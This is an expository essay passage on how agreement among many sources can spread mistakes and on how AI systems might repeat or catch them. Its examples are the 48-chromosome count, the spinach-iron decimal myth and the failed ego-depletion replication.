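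Like majority voting, the loop could reduce rare errors and reinforce popular ones. Suppose 100 pages answer a question, and 60 of them repeat the same falsehood. An AI system that always gives the most common answer then writes 100 new pages. The falsehood now appears on 160 of 200 pages, or 80%, although nobody has gathered new evidence. If only 40 of the original pages had been false, the new pages would all be right, and the false share would fall from 40% to 20%.

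### When the textbooks were wrong

Honest researchers can also agree on a mistake. From the 1920s until the mid-1950s, biology textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes. The zoologist Theophilus Painter hesitated between 46 and 48 before settling on 48 in 1923, and several later researchers reported the same number. In 1956, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan in Sweden published the correct count of 46. They had grown cells from embryonic lungs and treated them to spread the chromosomes apart, which made them much easier to count.

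The agreement probably lasted so long partly because it influenced new observations. Tjio and Levan mentioned that another group had suspended a study of liver cells because it couldn't find all 48 chromosomes. The group had repeatedly counted 46, the correct number, but treated this as a problem with its material.

An AI system that relied on the documents of 1950 would have said that humans have 48 chromosomes. Checking more textbooks, or asking other models trained on them, would have given the same wrong number. Photographs of cells might have helped, but when current models count the legs in an altered picture of an animal, they often give the expected number, and they might do the same with chromosomes. A system that controlled a laboratory could in principle have made better cell preparations, but it would still have needed a reason to question a number that hardly anyone disputed.

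Original records can also correct a claim that many sources repeat. Many writers have said that people once overestimated the iron in spinach tenfold because a 19th-century chemist misplaced a decimal point. Terence Hamblin told a version of this story in the *British Medical Journal* in 1981. When the criminologist Mike Sutton tried to trace it in 2010, he found no evidence of the decimal error. People often attribute Popeye's love of spinach to the supposed error, but Sutton found that the cartoon sailor had originally praised it for its vitamin A.

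Current AI systems could plausibly do this kind of research by following each citation back to an older one until they reach the chemist's figures or a source that gives no evidence. This works only if someone has digitised the old publications, and a missing record doesn't prove that the error never happened. But if a long chain of citations ends without evidence, that is a good reason to doubt the claim, even if a thousand later articles repeat it.

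Repeating a study with new data can overturn a large body of published research. *Ego depletion* is the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. A 2010 review combined 198 published tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large in psychology. In 2016, researchers at 23 laboratories all ran the same experiment, on 2,141 people in total, following a plan they had registered in advance. The average effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Supporters of the theory objected that the task was unsuitable, so the experiment didn't settle whether the effect ever occurs. But the agreement among the earlier tests had clearly made the evidence look stronger than it was.

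One likely cause of shared mistakes is that journals prefer to publish positive results. If studies that find no effect remain unpublished, the published ones will agree even when separate teams have done each experiment honestly. Reading more published studies doesn't remove the bias, because the studies that disagree are missing.

An AI system could have detected part of this problem from the published numbers. Small studies give less precise estimates, so if only positive results are published, the small studies in the literature will tend to show larger effects than the big ones. In 2014, Evan Carter and Michael McCullough used this kind of pattern in other researchers' published data to argue that the 2010 review had overestimated ego depletion, and that the true effect might be zero. The published data were enough to show that the agreement was weak evidence, but researchers needed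 new experiments on thousands of people to measure how small the effect was under a fixed procedure.
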